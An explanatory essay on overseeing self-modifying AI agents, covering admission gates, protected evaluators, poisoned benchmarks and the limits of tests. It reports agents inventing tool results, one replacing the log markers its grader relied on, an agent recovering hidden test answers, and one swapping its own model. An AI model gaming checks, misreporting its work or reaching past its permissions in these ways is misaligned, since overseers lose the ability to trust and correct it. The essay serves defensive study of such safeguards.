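Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, use scores on past cases, which are easier to obtain than a safe region. Their system surrounds an existing agent and controls which behavioural rules the agent may keep. The agent writes these rules for itself as text, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The system does not govern program code, and the model's weights stay fixed.

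It works in four stages: Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate. In Detect, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress after every turn on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score may only mean that a long task is unfinished, so the system tracks how the score changes. It flags a stall after ten turns without a meaningful gain if the best score so far is below 0.5, and a regression if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. It then examines the latest turn more closely, checking for example whether the agent called its tools correctly. If this check also finds a failure, the system saves the session to replay later.

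In the Notice stage, the system writes its finding to a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up. In the Heal stage, the agent inspects the record of the failure and writes a candidate rule. The Validate stage belongs to a gate that the agent cannot edit. The gate replays at most three sessions with the same kind of failure and at most two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on some metrics. The candidate rule is in force during the replay. If Δ(i, j) is the change in metric j on replayed case i, the gate keeps the rule when

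Δ(i, target) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed case i, and

Δ(i, j) > −0.05 for every replayed case i and every metric j.

The second condition takes precedence, so a rule that raises task completion by 0.30 on the failed case is still rejected if it lowers the coherence score of any replayed case by 0.06.

The system saves a session only after a confirmed failure, so every protected case failed on some metric and passed on others. It never saves sessions in which everything went well, so behaviour that has appeared only in those sessions has no protection.

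### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the system in 16 matched pairs, one for each combination of four models and four sets of tasks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The tasks covered everyday apps, the command line, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244.

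Replay led to 383 rejections. In 172 of them, the rule did not improve its target. In the other 211 (55%), the rule fixed the target failure but damaged something that had worked. A gate that tested only the original failure would have admitted all 211. This is the most direct evidence so far that a self-modifying system cannot simply keep every change that helps with the problem at hand.

The true rate of such damage could be higher or lower than 55%. The gate checked at most two protected cases each time, so it probably missed some side effects. But agents also vary from run to run, and a chance drop of 0.05 in a single comparison is enough for a rejection. One round can involve around 20 comparisons (up to five sessions with at least four metrics each). Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have led to the same decision.

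The effect on the agents' performance was positive but small:

| Measure | Better with the system | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task-completion score | 16 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Success on the first attempt | 14 pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Success on all four attempts | 12 pairs | 4 | 0 |

Only two of the 16 confidence intervals for the change in task-completion score exclude zero. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 on the shop tasks. All 16 scores rose, which would be unlikely if the system had no effect, though the pairs share tasks and are not independent.

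Even if the gain is real, the gate may not have caused it. The agents in the comparison group wrote no lasting rules, so the benefit could come from having rules rather than from testing them. Tayebati and colleagues describe the experiment that would settle this, in which the same agent adopts its rules immediately, but they did not run it. The system also raised total costs by 72% and made tasks take about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

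### Why a forward trial is weaker than replay

Some sessions cannot be replayed. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, testing one rule would have meant rebuilding the whole task environment. In such cases, the gate runs a forward trial. It leaves the rule in force for the next three sessions and counts how many show the original failure. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05.

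The three new sessions involve different tasks, so a run of easy ones can make a rule seem to have fixed the failure when it hasn't. The trial also has no protected cases and therefore cannot detect side effects. When there is no record of how often the failure used to occur, the gate uses a default rate of 100%, and a rule passes unless the failure appears in all three sessions. On Terminal-Bench, the gate kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed.

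Forward trials may have decided most of the outcomes. Replay accounts for 420 of the 1,244 rules that the gate kept, and Tayebati and colleagues attribute the other verdicts to forward trials. If that attribution is right, about two-thirds of the accepted rules were never tested for side effects. This estimate is rough because their separate count of validation events gives replay a larger share.

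A forward trial, which is what most people would mean by trying a change and seeing how it goes, provided weaker evidence than replay. Replay is closer to a regression test whose cases come from real use. It keeps the main advantage of observation, that nobody has to imagine the cases, and it compares the old and new behaviour on the same task.

Replay should work quite well for code in some respects. A function like trim_history() gives the same output for the same input, so a harness could easily rerun it on thousands of stored conversations. But a code edit, unlike a text rule, can directly break the system that records and scores the sessions. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent has no access to that system and is not trying to get around it. They also found that one agent's advantage became a deficit as it accumulated rules, even though every rule had passed the gate.

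### Governed runtime evolution

*Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) proposes a similar discipline for nearly everything in a harness, including prompts, tools, workflows, evaluators and the rules for compressing memory. It builds on *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey that describes testing harness changes in a sandbox against a fixed regression suite, with human approval for risky changes.

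Under Garralda-Barrio's scheme, every change comes with a contract. For the new trim_history(), the agent might have written this one:

| The contract has to state | An invented entry for trim_history() |
|---|---|
| The component that changes | The function that shortens conversations |
| The failure it addresses | Long conversations use too many tokens |
| The expected improvement | Fewer tokens per model call |
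| The invariants it preserves | Messages stay in their original order |
| An evaluation that could prove it wrong | A replay of long conversations |
| The conditions for rollback | A fall in the share of tasks completed |

Anything the agent creates then moves through stages: experimental, validated, trusted, canonical and, if it stops being useful, deprecated. Garralda-Barrio imagines an assistant that keeps receiving data in inconsistent formats and writes a script to clean them up. The script becomes a permanent tool only if it continues to work in later tests, and the system revises or retires it if the data change and it begins to fail. A dependency graph records what each tool depends on, which evaluation approved it, which version it came from and under what conditions it fails.

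Garralda-Barrio provides a reference implementation to illustrate the design's concepts but no benchmark showing that agents do better or break less under it. The design also requires more foresight than the Self-Healing Harness, because the agent has to list the invariants before the change runs. An agent that didn't know about the first message would have left it out, as in the table. And since the design allows evaluators to change, a flawed new evaluator could then approve other bad changes. Garralda-Barrio acknowledges this danger and relies on review and record-keeping to contain it, whereas Tayebati and colleagues prevent the agent from changing the evaluator.

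### Knowing what to measure

Checking a change in operation can reveal effects that nobody predicted. The effect of trim_history() on the safety filter would have appeared in a replayed conversation of 50 messages, even if nobody had known that the filter uses the function. This is an advantage over a dependency map, which may lack the connection, and over a proof, which may start from the wrong specification.

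But this check works only if the metrics count the consequence as bad. Suppose the Self-Healing Harness governed code, and one of its saved sessions was a request to tidy a folder. The old filter blocked a deletion, the agent never finished, and the session scored 0.4 for task completion. With the new trim_history(), the deletion goes through and the score rises to 0.9. The gate would keep the change because the target metric has improved by far more than 0.05 and no other metric has fallen, even though the improvement came from the harmful deletion.

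Tayebati and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the properties they measure, which concern how reliably the agent completes tasks. They note that a developer could add safety or permission signals to the same gate. If the gate had included a metric that dropped to zero whenever the agent deleted a file without asking, it would have rejected the new version on the first replay in which this happened. An engineer could write that metric without having read trim_history(), as long as they knew the agent was supposed to ask.

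## The case for keeping the checks out of the system's reach

A metric that drops to zero whenever the agent deletes a file without asking gives no protection if the agent can edit the metric. Every safeguard described so far has this weakness. An agent can make a proof easy by rewriting its specification, or make its tests pass by editing them. People who hold the fifth position therefore care more about where the checks are than about what kind they are. They want the evaluator, the admission gate, the rollback machinery and the means of shutdown kept outside the code that the agent can edit, and independent review of changes to the code it can edit.

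The argument applies even if the agent isn't hostile. A self-improving system keeps changes that raise its score, whether they make the agent better or alter how the score is calculated, and altering the calculation may take much less work. The agent that shortened trim_history() to save tokens could have reached its target by editing the token counter instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

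The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its self-edits on coding benchmarks. Its base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes reported using tools it had not used. When its input grew very long, it would write a command and an invented result as ordinary text, such as a report that six tests had run and passed. According to the developers' summary, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, these logs became part of the agent's context, so it later treated its changes as tested.

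Zhang and colleagues set the system to work on this problem. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a log, so the scoring program counted a false report. On each of three coding tasks, an agent with no false reports earned one point, plus up to one more for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

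Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage improved the logging of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting a claimed result when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It replaced the code that wrote the markers with a different log format, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program had no markers left to find.

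A check is out of the system's reach only if everything it reads is also out of reach. Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring program from the agent during self-modification, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they did not. The agent never touched the scoring program, but hiding it wasn't enough, because the program relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit. The safety filter in the trim_history() example has the same flaw.

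The developers caught the trick because the system's archive records every change and the version it came from. The experiment was small, but such edits may be common. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of five systems and found what they call tampering in all of them, including in more than half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. A language model labelled the edits, and tampering included any edit that broke an integrity rule, such as leaving a required result out of a record, even if the agent gained nothing from it. The findings therefore don't measure how often agents cheated deliberately.

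### Where to put the boundary

The instruction to leave the markers alone did not work, so designers who take this position enforce the boundary through the operating system. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping scoring programs, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. The logs should be append-only, meaning new entries can be added but nothing can change old ones. The survey adds that a harness must never control its own permissions.

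*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built this way. A fixed part of the system, called the kernel, runs each agent and each scoring program in a fresh sandbox with no network access by default. The agent's sandbox never contains the kernel's code, the private test data, the scoring programs or the passwords. Before grading an edit, the kernel rejects it if it changes even one byte of the kernel's files. TDAD's checksum on its evaluation script was a simpler version of this check.

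Comparing bytes is an unusually dependable form of protection because the designer doesn't have to understand an edit or foresee the trick behind it. But it doesn't ensure that the evaluator is good. The operator of the Infinity Machine wrote two verifiers that agents could exploit for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

The admission gate and the permissions need the same protection as the evaluator. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives an example in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval that the tool required. A reviewer who sees these edits one at a time may accept each one. If the tests and approvals are outside the editable code, the agent can make only the edit that gives the tool write access, and the tool still needs approval.

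If a check is badly designed, developers can be forced to extend the boundary around much of the harness. To protect the safety filter as it stands, they would have to freeze its configuration file, trim_history() and any code that handles the conversation before it reaches the filter. It would be better for the filter to read the rules directly from a protected file. Then the agent could keep rewriting trim_history() without being able to remove the filter's rules.

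### Thompson's compiler

The idea that a system can corrupt its own successors is older than language models. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could do it.

The compiler for the programming language C is written in C, so each version translates the next. One version can therefore pass information to the next without that information appearing in the source code. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise the symbol \v as a vertical tab. At first the compiler's source code must state that this is character number 11. Once that version has been compiled, the source code can say that \v means \v, because the compiler translating it already contains the number. Every later version of the compiler will also contain the number, even though the source code no longer states it.

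A hidden flaw can travel the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. He could then compile this version once and restore the original source code. Every compiler built from the clean source would still contain both changes and would still add the password to the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

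An agent that edits its own harness resembles a compiler that compiles itself, because each version produces the next. If the agent can also edit the programs that test and display its changes, then reading the changes or running the tests proves little. An independent check solves this problem, and David A. Wheeler described one for compilers in a 2009 dissertation. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden changes, the final output should match it byte for byte. A hidden change will show up as a difference unless the second compiler contains it too.

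Wheeler's test doesn't work directly on an agent, because two models asked to make the same improvement will write different code. But a bad instruction in a harness is usually easier to spot than Thompson's flaw, which left no trace in the source code, because a harness is mostly text that people can read.

### Poisoned benchmarks

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) investigated whether an outsider could plant a lasting flaw in a self-modifying agent by supplying its benchmark. They assume the attacker cannot change the agent's code or base model.

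Roesner and Kohno chose a flaw that does no visible damage. When a program opens a secure connection to a website, it normally checks the site's certificate to confirm whose site it is. Code that skips this check still works, but someone between the program and the site can read or alter the traffic. Roesner and Kohno made a poisoned benchmark that pushed agents towards skipping the check, and a clean benchmark with similar tasks. They let copies of the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents improve themselves on one of the two benchmarks for 4 to 12 generations. The resulting agents then solved ten ordinary tasks three times each, none of which gave any reason to skip the check.

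| System | Base model | Poisoned runs | Insecure solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
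| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 |

Agents that had evolved on the clean benchmark never skipped the check. In SICA and Hyperagents, the contaminated agents had added a rule about disabling it to their own instructions and then applied the rule everywhere. Even on five tasks where the web connection was a minor part of a larger job, the contaminated agents of all three systems skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 solutions.

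The attack also failed in several ways. In early trials, the original Darwin Gödel Machine produced no insecure tools, and Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not do. The system's developers had written the original prompt to request general improvements and discourage changes that suit only the benchmark. They meant to prevent overfitting, and the protection against poisoning was apparently an accident. Even with the new prompt, gpt-oss-120b never used the insecure tool it had made, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made tools that were safe by default. The attack did succeed against Sonnet in the other two systems, so the harness may matter as much as the model, although the experiments did not vary the two separately.

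Most of the other flaws that Roesner and Kohno initially tried did not spread well. A later benchmark that targeted the checking of digital signatures had mixed success, with the three systems producing 43, 15 and 35 insecure solutions out of 48. Each combination was run only once or twice, which is enough to show that the attack is possible but gives little indication of how often it would work. Every task in the benchmark was poisoned, so it is unknown whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect.

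Removing the contamination was difficult. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version | 28 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
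| Benchmark written against this particular flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because it did not penalise the flaw. The targeted benchmark worked much better, but a defender has to know the flaw before writing one. Even with the targeted benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool and added a safe one.

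None of these agents had to tamper with the evaluator, because it was bad from the start. Keeping an evaluator out of the agent's reach does not protect against whoever wrote it. Roesner and Kohno suggest that developers combine any outside benchmark with one of their own that rewards properties such as security.

They also found that an agent can cheat even when it cannot edit its evaluator. In early trials of Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the version history of the coding tasks and recovered the hidden tests and reference answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tasks had the same leak. Roesner and Kohno fixed the leak in both systems, and the Hyperagents developers confirmed the problem and the fix.

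### Ouroboros

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent that rewrites its core code under many of these controls. A launcher and a supervisor, both outside the code that the agent edits, start the agent, watch its processes and can stop them. A separate repository holds almost everything else, including the prompts, tools, memory system and main loop.

After the agent prepares a change to itself, automatic checks first examine details such as version numbers and file sizes. The system then computes a fingerprint (a kind of checksum) of the change. A panel of several models reviews the change against the agent's constitution, a written set of principles that the agent cannot delete or replace. If too few reviewers take part, the system can't record the change as passed. Finally, the system computes the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if it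 no longer matches. Without this second fingerprint, an agent could show the panel a harmless edit and install a different one.

The agent's owner decides how much the agent may edit its own repository. The strictest setting blocks all changes, the middle one allows ordinary changes, and the loosest also allows changes to protected files if they pass review. The owner also decides whether another model reviews the whole repository for side effects.

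The operator's stop command goes to the supervisor, which ends every process before the agent handles the message, so even an agent that had rewritten itself to ignore such commands would stop. The spending limit is also external, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it. Razzhigaev and colleagues also worry about an agent that chooses its own base model, since a different model may be more capable or refuse fewer requests. They therefore treat a change of model as a configuration change that needs an audit. In September 2026, the security lab Irregular reported that an agent asked to fix an application had replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent itself, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

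Ouroboros keeps its stop command out of the agent's reach but not its admission gate, whose review logic is in the repository that the agent edits. Guards prevent the ordinary writing tools from changing protected files, but in the loosest setting the agent can propose such changes and the panel decides on them, so the gate can approve changes that weaken it. A stricter design would move the review logic to the supervisor's side of the boundary and let only a person change it.

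### Hope's first 161 days

Hope, the longest-running publicly documented copy of Ouroboros, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and had talked with about 3,600 people through seven channels, including web chat, voice and email. People can criticise it and suggest changes, but Hope decides which ones to make, and a public message cannot directly trigger a commit or a command.

In that time Hope made 1,085 self-modification commits, almost seven a day, and the system recorded 1,522 reviewed attempts at editing itself. In recent reviews the panel blocked 63.5% of attempts. At that rate, only about 556 of the 1,522 attempts would have passed, roughly half the number of commits, so either the panel used to block far fewer changes or the figures count different things.

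The blocking rate shows that the panel regularly rejects changes, but not how many of the blocked changes would have done harm or how many of the accepted ones did. A high rate could mean that the agent proposes many bad edits or that the reviewers object to trivial faults. A comparison with a similar agent that had no panel would help settle this, but the study follows only one agent.

One of Hope's repairs illustrates the risk of leaving the review process within the agent's reach. Its reviews of its own system kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model, so Hope rewrote the selection code to favour files that many other files import. The repair was reasonable and passed review, but it also changed the material given to reviewing models. A careless version could have left important files out of every later review.

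Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded case in which the agent resisted shutdown. That is weak evidence about an agent that changes seven times a day. The design is more reassuring, because the stop command runs outside the agent and so doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

### When the reviewers are models

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one harmful edit in ten. All three will miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same edits.

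Roesner and Kohno's experiments with SICA came close to the bad case. SICA's committee of three model judges with different prompts approved the rule that disabled certificate checks. In the runs with Qwen, all three judges endorsed making the rule universal, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes edits called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested making it conditional. The committee asked only for simpler guidance, and the rule stayed.

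They then added a judge with instructions to veto anything that raised a security problem. In the first round, this judge approved the change too, on the grounds that the insecure code applied only to test environments and that an agent with strict checks would fail there. Half of the resulting agent's solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure. In the next round the judge objected, and the following agent's solutions were all safe. A specialised reviewer seems to help, but benchmark performance can still influence its decisions. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score.

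Current models are fairly good at spotting tampering when that is their only task. Wang and colleagues planted bad edits among real ones, along with harmless edits for comparison. The best models found more than four-fifths of the bad edits but also flagged almost a tenth of the harmless ones. Those models had no stake in the benchmark. A developer could give an agent's reviewers the same narrow task and withhold the scores from them.

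Shared blind spots are a strong objection to relying on model review alone, but a weaker one to the fifth position as a whole, because its most important protections involve no judgement. A read-only file stays read-only, and an external stop command still works, even if every reviewer is wrong.

### The speed of human review

Human reviewers may have different blind spots from models, but they are slow. *It Rewrote Itself* (2026), a blog post by the agent's developer, describes an agent that opened its own source code, made two private functions available to the rest of the program and wrote 63 lines of tests. A second agent outside the first one's sandbox ran 236 tests, asked a model to review the change and merged it. The whole process took 56 seconds and involved no human. This was a small edit in one developer's project, but few people could even have read it properly in that time.

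Whether people can keep up depends on the scale. Hope's 1,522 attempts average between nine and ten a day, which one person could probably read. Anthropic's main repository gets more than 30,000 changes a day, far too many for people to review line by line.

Advocates of external checks reply that people don't need to read everything and can concentrate on the fixed part, which should be small and change rarely, and on cases that a machine sets aside for them. The Infinity Machine holds an edit for review when the gain from it is suspiciously large. New evaluators that its agents propose also take effect only after a human approves them, except in the system's autonomous mode. Roesner and Kohno cite an experiment in which even limited supervision greatly reduced the loss of safety as agents evolved. However, the supervisors were simulated, and real ones get tired and may start approving whatever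 reaches them.

Selective review will miss harmful edits that look ordinary. The edit to trim_history() would have looked like a modest saving of tokens and given a person no reason to review it. The protected file of rules would have prevented the damage even if nobody noticed the edit.

### Whether fixed parts hold a system back

Schmidhuber wanted his Gödel machine to be able to rewrite every part of itself, and some developers of self-improving agents have a similar ambition. Zhang and colleagues, whose Hyperagents can edit their own improvement procedure, argue that a fixed procedure limits what a system can become. Adding a higher level to improve the procedure only moves the limit to that level, and each further level has the same problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper likewise suggests that the system's fixed search loop may prevent progress from accelerating.

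The gains that Hyperagents made outside coding are a reason to let agents change how they look for improvements. But the evaluation stayed fixed throughout, so those gains provide no evidence that agents should control the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper mentions the option of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

A fixed evaluator does become less useful over time, because somebody has to replace a benchmark once an agent solves every task in it. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, the set of problems changes as the proof-writing agent improves. A fixed program outside the editable code still runs the proof checker Lean on every answer, and only results that Lean has verified, not the agent's own claims of success, can influence the choice of new problems. This works because mathematics has a checker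 that never needs to become harder, but most of what agents do has no such checker.

For other kinds of work, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a way to test a new evaluator before trusting it. Developers score a set of frozen agent versions with both the old and the new evaluator, then compare the verdicts with a reference that the system cannot edit. For the invented harness, the set would include versions of trim_history() whose effects in real use the developers already know. If the new evaluator accepted the version that dropped the agent's rules, the developers would reject the evaluator, even if it performed well on everything else.

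## Does passing the tests show that a change is safe?

Tests can miss an unsafe change even when the agent can't tamper with them. In the trim_history() example, the agent didn't change the tests and all of them passed, but its edit disabled the safety filter. Most self-modifying systems rely on tests of some kind, so it matters how much passing them proves.

### How a harmful change can pass

Most simply, a change can pass every test and still break something that no test runs, as happened with the safety filter. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a less obvious case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores a patch by running only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the same issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed.

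A test can also run the affected code and accept a wrong result. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where the task was to give another program a database password, which had to be text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The benchmark's test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail on a password stored as a number.

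Finally, a change may be fitted to the tests. An agent that sees a failing test can fix the cause or do just enough to make that test pass. Seeing the tests makes even an honest agent's results harder to interpret. In *SAFEdit*, Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues (2026) let an agent use test results to revise a failed edit up to three times, which raised its success rate by 17.4 percentage points. The success rate appears to have been measured with the same tests, so some of the gain may come from edits that work only on those tests.

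These weaknesses are common. Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All of the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the model-written tests may be too strict. The Django issue, for example, didn't mention passwords stored as numbers.

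### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose a changed system fails in a proportion p of real uses. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

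| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 1,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 100 a day |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 10 a day |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 1 a day |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | up to 1 every ten days |

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. That rate may be acceptable if a failure means untidy formatting, but not if it means deleting customers' files.

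The bound assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from real use, and a test suite usually meets neither condition. Developers write tests for the situations they think of, often with short, convenient inputs. You learn no more about long conversations from a hundred tests with ten-message conversations than from one. Tests that overlap also tend to pass or fail together. In TDAD's experiments, one bad patch broke 322 tests at once.

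Passing all 60,624 of Bun's tests would have supported a failure rate below 0.005% if the tests had been independent draws from real use, but they missed 19 regressions. If an agent keeps revising its edit until the tests pass, the tests have also helped to select the edit, so they are no longer an independent check on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

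Tests can also be much better than random trials at finding faults. Since trim_history() always returns the same result for the same input, one test with 21 messages will expose the fault if it checks the first message. Three hundred random conversations might all be too short to expose it. The value of a suite therefore depends on which tests it contains, and the 3/n bound doesn't account for that.

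### Coverage and mutation testing

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines (or of its possible branches) that the tests execute. The original trim_history() might contain these three lines of Python:

```
if len(messages) <= 40:
    return messages
return [messages[0]] + messages[-39:]
```

The third line shortens any conversation of more than 40 messages. A test with ten messages runs only the first two lines, so coverage is two-thirds and the tool would flag the third line, which is the one that matters. Adding a test with 50 messages that checks whether the result has 40 messages raises coverage to 100%.

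That still doesn't show that the tests would catch a mistake. Mutation testing measures this by putting small faults into the code and running the tests on each faulty version, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if a test fails. The table shows what would happen to four mutants of trim_history().

| Mutant | Ten messages, result unchanged | 50 messages, result has 40 | 50 messages, first message kept |
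|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only the last 39 | passes | fails | fails |
| Returns the last 40 | passes | passes | fails |
| Shortens only above 60 messages | passes | fails | passes |
| Shortens at 40 messages instead of 41 | passes | passes | passes |

The first two tests together have full coverage, but only the third kills the mutant that returns the last 40 messages and so drops the agent's rules. The mutant in the bottom row survives every test because it behaves the same as the original code. With exactly 40 messages, the first message plus the last 39 is the whole conversation. Such mutants are called equivalent, and no algorithm can recognise all of them, so a person or a model has to pick them out before the share of killed mutants is a useful measure of the tests.

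The agent's own edit kept only the last 20 messages, so it would have failed the test that expects 40. But the agent meant to shorten the result, which would have given it a legitimate reason to change the expected number to 20. After that, only the test of the first message would have blocked the edit.

Traditional mutation tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Yu and colleagues instead asked a language model for wrong fixes that looked plausible and passed the existing tests, then had models write tests to reject them. To keep the method practical, they search for relevant code only within the function or class that the patch changes. A similar search around trim_history() would have missed the safety filter. High coverage and a high mutation score for one function are weak evidence that other code relying on it still works.

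### Passing patches that maintainers reject

Experienced reviewers reject many patches that pass tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches by five AI models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four didn't know who or what had written the patches. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 seem to be patches that had failed, which METR used to check whether the tests reject good work.

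Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

The maintainers could reject a patch for not fixing the problem, breaking other code, or being badly written. A patch that is merely wordy or ignores a project's conventions isn't unsafe, so the share of harmful patches must be well below half. However, some patches that passed every test did break other code. METR acknowledges that the maintainers could not run the tests and that the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

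Rejections in ordinary projects reveal less about errors than one might expect. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. Projects merged 71.48% of them. The researchers then tried to establish why projects had not merged 600 others:

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of 600 |
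|---|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human review | 228 | 38% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 23% |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 | 17% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 | 3% |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 | 2% |

Thirty-eight pull requests were no longer available, and the rest went unmerged for various less common reasons. The 3% for incorrect code is not an error rate, because nobody looked closely at many of the others. A merge also doesn't prove that a change is safe. The automated checks caught many bad changes, and each additional failed check reduced the odds of a merge by about 15%. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied only bug fixes and found 12 reasons why 326 pull requests went unmerged.

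### Regressions during long maintenance

Most benchmarks give an agent a single task. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead asks agents to bring an old version of a real project up to a later version. The two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and another changes the code. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and the release used in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) has 226.

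Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression at any point, and only two, both Claude Opus models, managed more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so current models probably score higher.

These results show that an agent can satisfy its latest instructions while damaging earlier work. They don't show that regression tests are ineffective, because the agent that wrote the code was not allowed to run tests, and tests detected every regression in the count. An admission gate that reran the old tests after each edit could have rejected the edits that caused them.

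On tasks that the models solved, Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code with the human version, using an index of how easy code is to maintain. The index depends partly on the number of possible paths through the code. All 20 models scored worse than the humans, even though 15 followed surface style rules better. Both versions had passed the same tests, so passing them didn't show whether code would be easy to change later.

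### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good changes. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

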